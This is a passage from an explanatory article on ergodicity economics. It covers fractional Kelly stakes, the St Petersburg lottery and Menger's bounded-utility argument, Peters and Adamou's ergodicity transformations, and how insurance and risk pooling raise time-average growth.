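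Such caution makes sense even for someone who wants only long-run growth, because bettors rarely know the true probabilities. A gambler who believes that an even-money bet wins 60% of the time will stake 20% of their money on it. If the true figure is 55%, that is twice the correct stake, and long-run growth falls to almost exactly zero. Underestimating the probability by the same amount does much less harm. A gambler who believes the figure is 55% when it is really 60% will stake 10% and still get about three quarters of the possible growth.

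### An attempted reconciliation

Carr and Cherubini tried to derive Samuelson's cautious stakes from growth alone. Prices move faster on busy days than on quiet ones, so financial models often measure time with a market clock that runs at a random speed. Carr and Cherubini average wealth over the possible readings of this clock before they calculate its growth. If the clock's speed has a mean of 1, a variance of θ and a gamma distribution, the bettor should maximise the expected value of

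(R^(−θ) − 1)/(−θ),

where R is the growth factor for one round. This is isoelastic utility with η = 1 + θ, although Carr and Cherubini assumed no utility function. The bettor's apparent dislike of risk comes from the variability of the clock. When θ is zero, the clock runs steadily and the ordinary Kelly rule returns.

In *Betting Around the Clock Time Change and Long Term Model Risk*, Cherubini (2026) concludes that Kelly's stake is too large unless log returns are normally distributed. For an even-money bet with a 53% chance of winning, the Kelly fraction is 6%. With θ = 0.5, his criterion gives a stake of about 4%, and the stake above which wealth eventually shrinks falls from 12% to 8%. These results depend on the assumed clock, and an inverse Gaussian clock with the same variance gives results much closer to Kelly's.

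But Breiman's theorems apply even when returns are not normally distributed, as with a coin toss, so a bettor who stakes 6% on Cherubini's bet will almost surely overtake one who stakes 4%. Carr and Cherubini reach a different answer because their average over clocks is itself an expected value across parallel histories. In one long history, the clock's fast and slow periods average out to a speed of 1, and wealth grows at the rate Kelly calculated. Carr and Cherubini show that a growth criterion and a utility function can share a formula, but they do so by changing what "growth" means. A bettor who cares about the growth of their own wealth over time has no reason to adopt Carr and Cherubini's smaller stakes.

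### Staking everything

As η falls towards zero, the best stake on the 60/40 bet rises towards 100%. At zero, where utility is linear, the chooser stakes everything in every round. After ten rounds, expected wealth is 6.2 times the starting amount, but the chooser has a 99.4% chance of having nothing and a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times the starting amount. If play continues indefinitely, the chooser loses everything with probability one.

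With the 1.5/0.6 coin, the same chooser would even borrow, if lenders allowed it, until they had staked 2.5 times their wealth, where a single tail would leave them with nothing.

For any fixed number of rounds, these stakes give the highest expected wealth, so the linear chooser has calculated correctly. But a linear chooser who still has money always prefers another round to stopping. In a game with no fixed end, someone who always acts on that preference keeps betting until nothing is left, although stopping after any particular round would have given a positive expected value.

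Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, argued for something close to linear utility when the money is meant for charity. A second ten billion dollars adds little to one person's comfort, but it might help as many people as the first. Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* quotes an interview in which Rob Wiblin suggested that gambling $10 billion on an equal chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried agreed completely, saying that strategy is very different for someone maximising "the linear amount that you make".

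In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare, and he said he felt very strongly that the answer was yes. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of doubling the earth and a 49% chance of losing it. According to Advisor Perspectives' *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle* (2022), Bankman-Fried did not back away from the implications of maximising expected value, although in another interview he had suggested he might not invest all of his wealth. After ten rounds of Cowen's game, the expected number of earths is 1.22, but the chance that any remain is about 0.1%. The Kelly fraction for a bet at these odds is 2%.

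Kelly's theorem does not show that someone whose utility really is linear is wrong to maximise its expected value. *On Kelly and altruism* argues that Kelly's rule is not about maximising a utility function, and that people who have such a function should follow it without appealing to Kelly.

How much risk an altruist should take depends partly on whether the good they do is proportional to the money they give. A small donor's gift barely affects how much the next dollar can achieve, so the good it does is roughly proportional to its size. A donor with $10 billion can fund the best projects first and will probably achieve less per dollar with the rest, which is a reason to take less risk.

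It also matters whether donors reinvest. Someone who earns a new sum each year, bets it and gives away the proceeds is like Kelly's gambler with a dollar a week, and can maximise expected value without being ruined. But a donor who keeps staking an entire fund before giving any of it away will almost certainly give nothing. Having many such donors helps only if they pool their winnings. If 1,000 donors each staked everything on separate 60/40 bets, fewer than one of them, on average, would have any money left after 14 rounds.

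FTX's collapse in November 2022 is not a test of these arguments, because a jury later found that Bankman-Fried had committed fraud.

### When a loss can end the game

A bettor who wants growth can also have reason to stake less than the Kelly fraction. Kelly and Breiman assume that bettors can continue however little they have left, but brokers close accounts that fall too low, and creditors shut down failing firms. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) adds such a threshold. The bettor chooses one stake at the start and keeps to it for a fixed period. If wealth falls to the threshold, play stops and the bettor is left with an amount below it. The bettor maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth, so the Kelly fraction would be the best stake without the threshold.

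For wealth that changes continuously, Zhang and colleagues proved that the best fixed stake is strictly below the Kelly fraction whenever the bettor could reach the threshold before the period ends. Crossing it costs the bettor part of their remaining wealth and all their future growth. Let c be the drop in log wealth at the threshold, P the probability of crossing it, m the growth rate, and R the expected playing time lost. The threshold then lowers expected log wealth by

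cP + mR.

Both P and R increase with the stake. The growth curve is flat at its peak, so staking slightly less than the Kelly fraction gives up almost no growth. The bettor gains from the smaller stake because it makes crossing less likely.

Zhang and colleagues' main example is an even-money bet with a 55% chance of winning, for which the Kelly fraction is 10%. Over a very long period, the best stake is about 8.3% for a bettor who starts with 7.4 times the threshold amount, and 6.8% for one who starts with 2.7 times the threshold. If the loss from crossing the threshold is large enough, the best stake first falls as the period gets longer, because the bettor has more chances to reach the threshold. It then rises again, because the one-off loss matters less relative to growth over many rounds, but it never returns to the Kelly fraction.

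The result can reverse when wealth moves in jumps and crossing the threshold costs little. Suppose a bettor whose wealth falls below 100 must stop and keeps 90. If the bettor has 105, stakes 22% and loses, about 82 would be left, so stopping with 90 is better than continuing with 82. The threshold then limits the bettor's losses, as limited liability does for a company's owners, and the best stake can exceed the Kelly fraction.

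When crossing the threshold is costly, an observer who does not know about it will misread the bettor's caution. Every bettor in the model has logarithmic utility (η = 1), but applying the isoelastic formula to a stake of 6.8% would give an η of about 1.5, and a stake of 5% would give an η of 2. Two people with identical preferences could seem to differ in their attitude to risk only because one is closer to the threshold. Zhang and colleagues do not present this as a failure of expected utility theory, which their bettor obeys, and they have no data on how often it explains real caution. But their result means that a small stake alone does not show that a person dislikes risk more than a Kelly bettor does.

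## From the St Petersburg lottery to a general rule for evaluating gambles

Kelly's gambler can choose how much to stake, but a lottery buyer can only accept or refuse a ticket at a fixed price. The St Petersburg lottery became famous because its expected value is infinite, although almost nobody would pay much to play it. Peters argued in 2011 that a buyer should judge the ticket by its effect on the long-run growth of their wealth, which leads to a modest price. Peters later worked with Gell-Mann and Adamou to extend the argument to other gambles. Their general rule is to find an ergodicity transformation, a function of wealth whose changes are ergodic, and choose the gamble that gives this function the highest expected rate of change.

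### A lottery with an infinite expected value

A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The lottery pays $1 if the first head comes on the first toss, $2 if it comes on the second, $4 if it comes on the third, and 2^(n−1) dollars if it comes on toss n. The chance that the first head comes on toss n is 1/2^n, so the expected payout is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …,

which grows without limit. A person who cared only about expected value would pay any price for a ticket. Yet half of all tickets pay $1, and seven eighths pay $4 or less.

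Nicolas Bernoulli's 1713 version of the game has a player roll a die until it shows a six, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. The Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728. The puzzle is named after the journal of the St Petersburg academy, which published Daniel Bernoulli's solution in 1738.

No seller could pay the largest prizes, so the expected payout is finite. Peters calculates that limiting the prizes to about $1 billion reduces it to about $15, because each possible toss adds only 50 cents. But he also reports that people are rarely willing to pay more than $10, so the seller's limited funds don't fully explain their reluctance.

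### Bernoulli's logarithm

Daniel Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, published in Latin in 1738 and in English in 1954, argues that a lottery ticket can be worth different amounts to different people. Suppose a very poor man holds a ticket that will pay 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. Bernoulli thought the poor man would be wise to sell it for 9,000 ducats and a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price.

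To explain this, he assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. In modern notation, du = k dx/x, where x is wealth and k is a constant, and adding up these small gains gives u = k ln x. With this function, he found that the lottery is worth exactly 2 ducats to someone who owns nothing else, about 3 to someone with 10 ducats, about 4 to someone with 100 and about 6 to someone with 1,000. He counted earning power as wealth, pointing out that a beggar who collects ten ducats a year would not accept a single payment of fifty to stop begging.

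Cramer had proposed a square root instead of a logarithm. He applied it to the prize alone, so the ticket is worth about 2.9 ducats to every player, whatever their other wealth. Bernoulli quoted Cramer's letter with approval and treated the two theories as nearly the same. He defended his own theory on the grounds that it agreed with experience, and didn't claim that utility had to be logarithmic.

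### Peters's answer

Peters gets the logarithm from compounding. If a buyer with wealth w pays c for a ticket and the first head comes on toss n, the round multiplies their wealth by

rₙ = (w − c + 2^(n−1))/w.

Suppose that the buyer faces these same factors, with the same probabilities, in every round. Over a large number of rounds T, the factor rₙ comes up about T/2^n times. Taking the logarithm of the product of all the factors and dividing by T gives the time-average growth rate,

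g = ½ ln(w − c + 1) + ¼ ln(w − c + 2) + ⅛ ln(w − c + 4) + … − ln w.

This sum is finite because the probabilities halve with each toss, while the logarithm of a large prize increases by only about 0.69. The buyer should accept any price at which g is positive, so the highest acceptable price is the one at which g is zero. With $100, that price is $4.36, since

½ ln 96.64 + ¼ ln 97.64 + ⅛ ln 99.64 + … = ln 100.

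| Buyer's wealth | Highest acceptable price |
|---|---|
| $1 | $1.67 |
| $100 | $4.36 |
| $1,000 | $5.97 |
| $1,000,000 | $10.94 |

Doubling a buyer's wealth raises the acceptable price by about 50 cents, unless the buyer is very poor. Only someone with about $290 billion would accept a price of $20. The buyer with $1 would have to borrow 67 cents, and would have 33 cents left if the first toss came up heads.

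The sum equals the expected change in logarithmic utility, so Peters and a person with logarithmic utility would pay the same price. Peters still advises against saying that the time average justifies logarithmic utility. In his account, the logarithm describes how wealth accumulates and has nothing to do with how useful the buyer finds money.

The derivation requires constant growth factors, but a buyer's wealth changes after every round, which changes the factors for a $4.36 ticket. Peters replies that the order of multiplication does not matter, so rounds with the same wealth and ticket price can be grouped together. He assumes that such rounds keep recurring, which is doubtful for someone whose wealth grows steadily, because they will have a given level of wealth only a limited number of times. Peters and Gell-Mann avoid the difficulty by defining multiplicative repetition with constant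 factors. For the lottery, this means that the price and prizes rise and fall in proportion to the buyer's wealth. A buyer whose $100 became $200 would next face a price of $8.72 and prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on.

Averaging over time gives a finite price, and so resolves the paradox, only if gains and losses compound. Suppose instead that the price and the prizes stay fixed in dollars and that the buyer can go into debt. The average prize over T rounds is then typically about half the base-2 logarithm of T, so it keeps rising with T. The buyer would eventually come out ahead at any price, though at $20 a ticket, breaking even would take roughly a trillion rounds.

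### How to charge for the ticket

Pierre-Simon Laplace retold Bernoulli's solution in 1814, and Peters and Gell-Mann distinguish two criteria that they attribute to the two men. Under Laplace's criterion, the buyer subtracts the price from each possible outcome and then calculates the expected change in log wealth, as in the sum above. Under what they call Bernoulli's criterion, the buyer calculates the expected gain in log wealth from a free ticket, and then subtracts the log wealth lost by paying the price and winning nothing:

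½ ln((w + 1)/w) + ¼ ln((w + 2)/w) + … − ln(w/(w − c)).

A buyer with $100 would pay at most $4.20 for a ticket under Bernoulli's criterion and $4.36 under Laplace's. Bernoulli's limit is lower because his criterion compares the ticket's cost with the buyer's wealth before any prize.

In *The trouble with Bernoulli 1738*, Peters calls Bernoulli's treatment of the price technically flawed, and his 2011 paper states that Bernoulli never wrote down the version that Laplace used. That is not quite right. Bernoulli's general discussion does set the largest stake by balancing the utility lost against the expected gain. But for the lottery itself he gives the equation

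√(a + 1 − x) × ⁴√(a + 2 − x) × ⁸√(a + 4 − x) × … = a,

where a is the buyer's wealth and x is the price. Taking logarithms of both sides gives exactly Laplace's criterion. Bernoulli added that the difference between this price and the ticket's value to someone who already owns it is very small for a wealthy buyer.

### Menger's case for bounded utility

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger argued that logarithmic utility resolves only the original lottery, because larger prizes can make expected utility infinite. In his version, a player with wealth W who throws the first head on toss n receives W × e^(2^n) − W. For someone with $100, the first three prizes are about $639, $5,360 and $298,000. A free ticket raises log wealth by 2^n with probability 1/2^n, so each possible n adds 1 to the expected gain in log wealth, which is therefore infinite.

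Menger thought it obvious that no normal person would risk a large part of their fortune on this game. He concluded that a utility function must be bounded, meaning that no amount of money can raise utility above some fixed ceiling. The economist Kenneth Arrow restated the argument in 1951 for any unbounded function. If utility has no ceiling, the game can offer a prize with a utility of 2 for the first toss, 4 for the second, and so on. Expected utility is then infinite, and Arrow inferred that the player would pay any finite amount to play. Samuelson and Markowitz also accepted Menger's result.

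Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, raises two objections. Menger's smallest prize is more than six times the player's wealth, so a player who pays their entire $100 for a ticket will finish with at least $639 and risks nothing. Menger also left the ticket price out of his calculation. The logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, and if the ticket price were $739, a head on the first toss would leave the player with nothing. A player who follows Laplace's criterion must therefore refuse to pay $739 or more, even though the expected gain from a free ticket is infinite.

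This refutes the claim that someone with logarithmic utility would pay any finite amount, but much of Menger's objection still holds. Peters also considers a game that pays e^(2^n), so the first three prizes are $7.39, $54.60 and $2,981. By the growth-rate criterion, a player with $1,000 should accept any price below $1,007.39. At a price of $1,007.38, they have a 50% chance of finishing with one cent and a 75% chance of finishing with less than $50. The growth rate is infinite at both this price and $1, so the criterion does not favor the cheaper ticket. Peters concedes that real people would be unwise to follow the criterion literally in such games, because it assumes they can play as often as they like.

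Modern versions of the argument state the prizes directly in units of utility. A game that pays 2^n units has infinite expected utility, so it is better than any prize it can pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how this conflicts with the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. If C is better than B and B is better than A, the axiom requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. But if C has infinite utility, any mixture with a positive chance of C is better than B. Anyone who applies the axiom to such games must therefore accept bounded utility. Peters's point about the ticket price does not affect this argument.

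Peters and Gell-Mann offer a different defence. The amount of money in the world is finite, so the utility anyone can get from it is finite too, even if the utility function has no upper bound. In Menger's game for a player with $100, the fifth prize would be about $7.9 quadrillion, which is more than the world's total wealth. If the game pays only the first four prizes and otherwise refunds the ticket, the growth rate is finite at any price below $739. This limit hardly changes what the player should do, because the highest acceptable price is still about $738.60.

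### A lottery offered only once

Nicolas Bernoulli did not mention repetition in his letter, and a buyer might never see such a lottery again. A person with $1,000 who buys one ticket for $5.97 has a seven-in-eight chance of losing money. The growth rate is zero at this price only because rare large prizes offset the usual small losses.

Peters and Gell-Mann consider the idea of an isolated gamble ill-conceived, because the result of any gamble affects what a person can do afterwards. Someone who loses their house cannot bet it again. The only real one-off gamble they can think of is a bet on a coin toss after which the player dies, and they say their methods are not meant for such cases.

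Their argument works best when the lottery is one of many risks in a person's life. Changes in log wealth add up even if every gamble is different. If the gambles are independent and none is too large, the total change over a long time will be close to the sum of the expected changes. A single ticket can therefore contribute to long-run growth without being repeated. The buyer with $1,000 risks about half of one percent of their wealth, which is small enough.

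Even so, the averaging takes many rounds. For the buyer with $100, prizes of $128 or more supply about a quarter of the expected gain in log wealth that offsets the ticket price, and the buyer has a 46% chance of winning none of these prizes in 100 rounds. Samuelson's objection to Kelly's rule also applies, since a gamble that almost surely helps in the long run can still be a bad choice over any finite period for someone who strongly dislikes losses.

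Menger's games do not fit the description, because a single game could outweigh everything else that happens to the player. Peters calls such a game a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and writes that here "mathematics must shrug its shoulders and admit defeat". He also suggests that people's intuitions about single lotteries come from a long evolutionary history of repeated decisions. That may explain why people refuse to pay much, but it doesn't show that they are right to refuse when the offer comes only once.

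Imagining that a gamble is repeated can also give more than one answer about its value. In the Pasadena game, a relative of the St Petersburg lottery, a player whose first head comes on toss n wins 2^n/n units if n is odd and pays that amount if n is even. Adding the expected payments in toss order gives 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, or about 0.69, but adding them in a different order can give any total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran found that if a player fixes a large number of rounds in advance, the average payoff will very probably be close to 0.69. A player who can decide after each round whether to stop can almost certainly make as much profit as they want, whatever the price per round. Easwaran prefers the calculation with a fixed number of rounds, but a player offered the game once cannot tell from the offer which kind of repetition to imagine.

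### Finding the ergodicity transformation

Peters and Gell-Mann conclude that to evaluate a gamble, a person must know how its effects combine with those of later gambles, as well as its possible outcomes and their probabilities. They worked out how to evaluate gambles under additive and multiplicative dynamics. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2026; first released in 2018) extends this work to many other cases.

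Peters and Adamou assume that a person wants to have more wealth eventually. Given two ways for wealth to develop, the person should therefore choose the one whose probability of being ahead approaches one over time. Average gains in dollars per year do not always identify it, because if two investments both grow exponentially, the average gain per year tends to infinity for both. The logarithm of each investment's value, however, grows at a finite average rate. The larger of two amounts always has the larger logarithm, so the investment with the higher rate will end up ahead.

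The general method is to look for an increasing function of wealth, v(x), whose average rate of change over one long history equals its expected rate of change. This will be true if the changes in v are independent and have the same probability distribution at every level of wealth. The person then chooses the gamble with the highest

expected change in v ÷ time taken.

Under additive dynamics, wealth meets this condition without being transformed, so v(x) = x and the person maximises the expected change in wealth. Under multiplicative dynamics, multiplying wealth by r always adds ln r to log wealth, so v(x) = ln x and the person follows Kelly's rule.

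For wealth that changes continuously, there is a direct way to find v. Write the change in wealth over a short time dt as

dx = a(x) dt + b(x) dW,

where dW is the same random term as in geometric Brownian motion, a(x) is the drift at wealth x, and b(x) is the size of the fluctuations there. A small change in x changes v by v′(x) times as much, where v′ is the slope of v. The fluctuations in v therefore have size v′(x) × b(x). They are the same at every level of wealth only if

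v′(x) = β/b(x)

for some constant β. If fluctuations have a constant size, the slope is constant and v is a straight line. If they are proportional to wealth, the slope is proportional to 1/x and v is a logarithm. The drift plays no part in this step, so the way fluctuations depend on wealth is enough to determine v.

### Cramer's square root as a growth process

Peters and Adamou also find the dynamics that match Cramer's square root. In a coin game with these dynamics, heads adds 2 to the square root of a player's wealth and tails subtracts 1. A player with $100 has a square root of 10, which becomes 12 or 9, so their wealth becomes $144 or $81. A player with $10,000 gains $404 or loses $199. The richer player's gains and losses are larger in dollars but smaller as a share of wealth, so the game falls between additive and multiplicative dynamics.

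The changes in the square root of wealth have the same distribution on every toss, so v(x) = √x. Its expected change is ½ per toss. After 100 tosses, a player who started with $100 typically has √x of about 60, or about $3,600. Expected wealth is only slightly higher, at about $3,800. The game needs a rule for players whose square root falls to zero, which happens to about 0.8% of those who start with $100.

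In the continuous version, the square root v has a constant drift α and fluctuations of constant size β. Wealth is v², and a small change dv increases it by 2v dv + (dv)². Over a short time dt, the squared term amounts to β² dt, so

dx = (2α√x + β²) dt + 2β√x dW.

The fluctuations are proportional to √x, as expected.

The three transformations can lead to different decisions even when the amounts of money are the same. Suppose a person with $100 can bet on a coin toss, gaining $50 on heads and losing $40 on tails.

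| How later rounds work | Transformation | Expected change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | x | +5 | Accept |
| Square root | √x | −0.003 | Refuse, narrowly |
| Multiplicative | ln x | −0.053 | Refuse |

Each row describes a different continuation of the same first toss. In the additive case, the next toss again adds $50 or subtracts $40. In the multiplicative case, it multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. In the square-root case, it adds a fixed amount to the square root of wealth or subtracts a fixed amount from it.

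More generally, fluctuations proportional to x^η lead to the isoelastic utility function with parameter η. The faster fluctuations grow with wealth, the larger η is, and economists interpret a larger η as stronger aversion to risk. Peters and Adamou also work through a case in which fluctuations shrink as wealth grows. The transformation then curves upwards, like the utility function of a risk-seeking person. Poor people have a reason to take large risks under these dynamics, because anyone who becomes rich is likely to stay rich.

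### When no transformation exists

Making the fluctuations in v constant is only half of the task, because its drift must be constant too. By Itô's formula, the drift of v is

a(x)v′(x) + ½b(x)²v″(x),

where v″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Substituting v′ = β/b turns this into β(a/b − b′/2), where b′ is the slope of b. For the drift of v to equal a constant α, the drift and fluctuations of wealth must satisfy

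a(x) = b(x) × (α/β + b′(x)/2).

If b is constant, a must also be constant. If b(x) = σx, a must be proportional to wealth. Setting a(x) = μx and v(x) = ln x gives α = μ − σ²/2, the growth rate of geometric Brownian motion.

Some ordinary situations do not meet this condition. Suppose a worker saves $20,000 a year from a salary and invests it in the asset with 6% drift and 20% volatility. The fluctuations are proportional to wealth, so the only candidate for v is the logarithm. But the drift of log wealth is 4% plus 20,000/x, where x is the worker's wealth in dollars. This is 24% a year for a worker with $100,000, 6% for one with $1 million and 4.2% for one with $10 million. Because the drift depends on wealth, no ergodicity transformation exists in Peters and Adamou's framework, and no utility function of wealth alone gives growth-optimal choices in their sense.

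The worker's log wealth still grows at 4% a year in the very long run, once the salary has become unimportant. But a decision based on that rate would ignore the salary. The problem is worse if the asset's own time-average growth rate is negative. Savings then keep replacing investment losses, and wealth fluctuates within a stable range. Someone who saves $200,000 a year will typically be ten times as rich as someone who saves $20,000, yet the long-run growth rate is zero for both.

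Choosing between different kinds of dynamics raises a further difficulty. Compare an income of $1 million a year, kept as cash, with a single dollar in an account that grows at 1% a year. The criterion of being ahead after a long enough time favours the account, even though it takes about 2,150 years to overtake the cash.

Peters and Adamou also prove a result in the opposite direction. For any invertible utility function with a smooth enough inverse, they construct wealth dynamics under which maximising expected utility is growth-optimal. The proof assumes utility can rise or fall without limit, but many utility functions have a floor or a ceiling. They note that such functions need additional conditions at the limits, which matter a great deal for isoelastic utility with η above 1, because it has a ceiling. With η = 2 and a wealth of $100, utility is 0.99 and its ceiling is 1. If utility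 drifts upwards by 0.001 a year, it reaches the ceiling after ten years on average, where wealth is infinite. Steady long-run growth therefore cannot explain why someone has a constant η of 2.

### What the rule shares with expected utility theory

A person who follows expected utility theory chooses the gamble with the highest expected change in u, their utility function. A person who maximises long-run growth chooses the one with the highest expected change in v per unit of time. If all the gambles take equally long, the two people always make the same choice when u is the same function as v, or when u is v multiplied by a positive constant, with another constant added, because these constants don't affect the ranking. Researchers disagree about what this match implies for expected utility theory.

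In expected utility theory, the function describes a person's preferences, so two people in identical circumstances may have different functions. Peters and Adamou instead derive it from how wealth changes. On their account, two people who face the same dynamics should choose alike, and one person should choose differently when the dynamics change. Researchers have tested this prediction in experiments.

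The prediction is informative only if researchers establish the dynamics independently of people's choices. Peters and Adamou suggest that a person's observed utility function reveals the wealth process they believe they are in. But if almost any utility function matches some process, a researcher could explain almost any pattern of choices by attributing a suitable belief to the person, and the theory would be as flexible as the one it is meant to replace.

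The other difference is the time each decision takes. Peters and Gell-Mann point out that early writers on gambling left out the duration of a gamble, in effect setting it to one. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025), which applies ergodicity economics to game theory, defines a gamble as a set of outcomes, their probabilities and a duration. Suppose one gamble raises expected log wealth by 0.02 and takes a day, while another raises it by 0.03 and takes a week. Someone with logarithmic utility who can play only once, and has nothing else to do with the time, should choose the second. If both gambles can be repeated, the first is better, because playing it daily raises expected log wealth by 0.14 a week.

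Expected utility theory gives the same answer if the person compares whole weeks instead of single gambles. It takes time into account only if whoever describes the options includes it, whereas the formula for the growth rate already includes duration.

Peters assumes that each round of the St Petersburg lottery takes the same time, however many tosses it needs. If every toss took a minute instead, an average round would last two minutes, and the growth rate per minute would be half the growth rate per round. The highest acceptable price would stay the same, because halving a growth rate does not change whether it is positive. But a buyer choosing between this lottery and a faster gamble would need to know how long the tosses take.

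## Insurance and pooling

An insurance company has to charge more than it expects to pay in claims, so buying insurance lowers the customer's expected wealth and raises the insurer's by the same amount. Both can still increase the time-average growth rate of their wealth, because the same loss takes a larger share of a small fortune than of a large one. People can also raise their growth rates without an insurer by sharing their gains and losses with each other.

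### A ship bound for Amsterdam

*Insurance makes wealth grow faster* (Peters and Adamou, 2015) uses the example of a St Petersburg merchant with $100,000 who sends a ship to Amsterdam. The ship has a 95% chance of arriving and earning the merchant $4,000. If it sinks, replacing it costs $30,000. For a fee of $1,800, an insurer offers to pay $34,000 if the ship sinks, which covers both the ship and the missed profit. With insurance, the merchant gains $2,200 whether or not the ship sinks.

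Without insurance, the merchant's expected gain is

0.95 × 4,000 − 0.05 × 30,000 = 2,300.

The contract thus costs the merchant $100 in expected wealth, and the insurer gains the same amount. The time-average growth rates per voyage are

0.95 ln 1.04 + 0.05 ln 0.70 = 1.94% without insurance, and

ln 1.022 = 2.18% with it.

An insurer with $1 million also grows faster by accepting the contract, though only by

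0.95 ln 1.0018 + 0.05 ln 0.9678 = 0.0072%.

Both parties gain at any fee between about $1,728 and $2,038. The insurer needs about $28 more than the expected claim of $1,700 to offset the effect of volatility on its growth, and the merchant can pay up to $338 more than the expected claim. The contract depends on the insurer being richer. An insurer with less than about $295,000 would grow more slowly by accepting the risk for $1,800. One with $100,000 would need a fee of $2,047, which is more than the merchant should pay.

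These growth rates assume multiplicative dynamics, so a merchant who becomes twice as rich sends twice as much to sea. With one voyage a month for ten years, the results are:

| Wealth after 120 voyages, from a start of 1 | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Median | 10.3 | 13.6 |

After ten years, the uninsured merchant still has a 44% chance of being the richer of the two. This happens if the uninsured merchant loses no more than five ships, and the average number of losses is six.

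### Risk aversion as an explanation

Economists usually explain insurance by risk aversion. A customer whose utility rises more slowly as wealth increases will pay more than the expected claim to avoid a large loss. The isoelastic family of utility functions gives these limits for the ship:

| η | Most the merchant would pay | Least the insurer would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,700 | $1,700 |
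| 0.5 | $1,859 | $1,714 |
| 1 | $2,038 | $1,728 |
| 2 | $2,466 | $1,757 |

As with the St Petersburg lottery, logarithmic utility (η = 1) gives the same limits as the growth calculation. Any η above zero allows a premium that both sides would accept, so the fact that people buy insurance does not favour either explanation.

Peters and Adamou took up the subject after Kenneth Arrow said in 2014 that economic theory had no satisfactory answer to why insurance contracts exist. They object that utility functions can be chosen to fit almost any behaviour, and that risk aversion describes the merchant's decision without explaining it. Their own account assumes that the merchant's wealth is multiplicative and that the merchant wants it to grow as fast as possible. They argue that these assumptions are easier to check, since researchers can measure how wealth changes more easily than how much people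 value it.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to change how later gains and losses combine while keeping the merchant's wealth and the immediate risk the same. Suppose the merchant always sends one ship, whatever their wealth, and can borrow after a loss. Gains and losses then add up instead of compounding, and a merchant who maximises growth should pay no more than $1,700. A merchant with a fixed logarithmic utility function and $100,000 would still pay up to $2,038. If two merchants with the same wealth and business had different limits, that would also support the risk aversion explanation, which allows η to differ between people.

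Evidence on who buys insurance fits neither explanation well. Both imply that a merchant with $1 million should pay only slightly more than the expected claim to insure the same ship, at most $1,728 under logarithmic utility. But in *Wealth and Insurance Choices*, Gropper and Kuhnen (2025) found that richer Americans had better life insurance than poorer ones, after allowing for how much their dependants would need. Differences in prices, education, employment and attitudes to risk did not explain the pattern among the 63,000 people in their data. Life insurance is an odd test of a theory about the growth of the buyer's own wealth, since it pays out after the buyer has died. However, Gropper and Kuhnen reported in a 2021 working paper with the same title that richer people had better property insurance too.

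### Insurance between neighbours

In computer simulations by Peters and Benjamin Skjold, agents took turns facing a risk and could pay another agent to take it over. Those who signed a contract whenever it raised both parties' growth did better over time than those who judged contracts by expected wealth. Wand, Kamps and Skjold (2024), in *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network*, placed 4,096 such agents on a grid and let each deal only with its four nearest neighbours. A randomly chosen agent faced an equal chance of losing 60% of its wealth or gaining 140%.

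This gamble has an expected gain of 40%, but an agent that always took it alone would lose about 2% per gamble in the long run. If two neighbours are equally rich, the first can therefore pay up to 2.0% of its wealth to get rid of the gamble, and the second can accept it for 1.4%. All the agents gained from such contracts, but rich and poor neighbourhoods formed, and agents tended to keep their places in the ranking for a long time. In the earlier simulations, the richest agent became a kind of insurance company. Its growth slowed once it was too large for any other agent to insure.

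The contracts in this model transfer the whole gamble, which wastes most of its value. At a fee halfway between the two limits, each neighbour's growth improves by less than half a percentage point. If they split the gamble instead, each would have an equal chance of losing 30% or gaining 70%, and their wealth would grow by 8.7% on average.

### Sharing after every toss

Players of the 1.5/0.6 coin can split their risks in the same way. Suppose that two players with equal wealth each toss their own coin, add their money together and divide it equally before the next round. Both have 1.5 times their previous wealth if they throw two heads, 0.6 times if they throw two tails, and 1.05 times if they throw one of each. Their growth rate is

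¼ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 1.05 + ¼ ln 0.6 = −0.2%,

compared with about −5% for a player alone. Three players who share grow at

⅛ ln 1.5 + ⅜ ln 1.2 + ⅜ ln 0.9 + ⅛ ln 0.6 = 1.6%.

| Players who share | Time-average growth per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5.3% |
| 2 | −0.2% |
| 3 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 3.9% |
| 100 | 4.8% |
| No limit | 4.9% |

Sharing doesn't change the coins or each player's expected wealth, which still grows by 5% per round. It helps because it moves money from winners to losers after every round, so no player's wealth depends entirely on their own coin flips. Sharing only once, at the end of a long game, would not help, because nearly all of the players would have lost most of their money by then. Yaari and Solomon (2008), in *Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments*, gave the formula for any number of players and compared sharing with rebalancing a portfolio. They also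 showed that a group may have to reach a critical size before sharing produces long-run growth. With a coin that doubles wealth or cuts it to a third, two players who share still lose in the long run, but three gain.

Merchants could use the same method instead of buying insurance. If three equally rich merchants pooled all their wealth after each voyage, their wealth would grow at 2.18%, slightly faster than that of a merchant who pays $1,800 for cover. With ten merchants, it would grow at 2.25%.

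In *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, Peters and Adamou derive a general formula for wealth that follows geometric Brownian motion. Suppose that N members start a short time step dt with equal wealth y. The wealth of member i changes by

y(μ dt + σ dWᵢ),

where the random terms dWᵢ are independent and each has variance dt. After the members share equally, each one's wealth has changed by the average,

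y(μ dt + σ(dW₁ + … + dW_N)/N).

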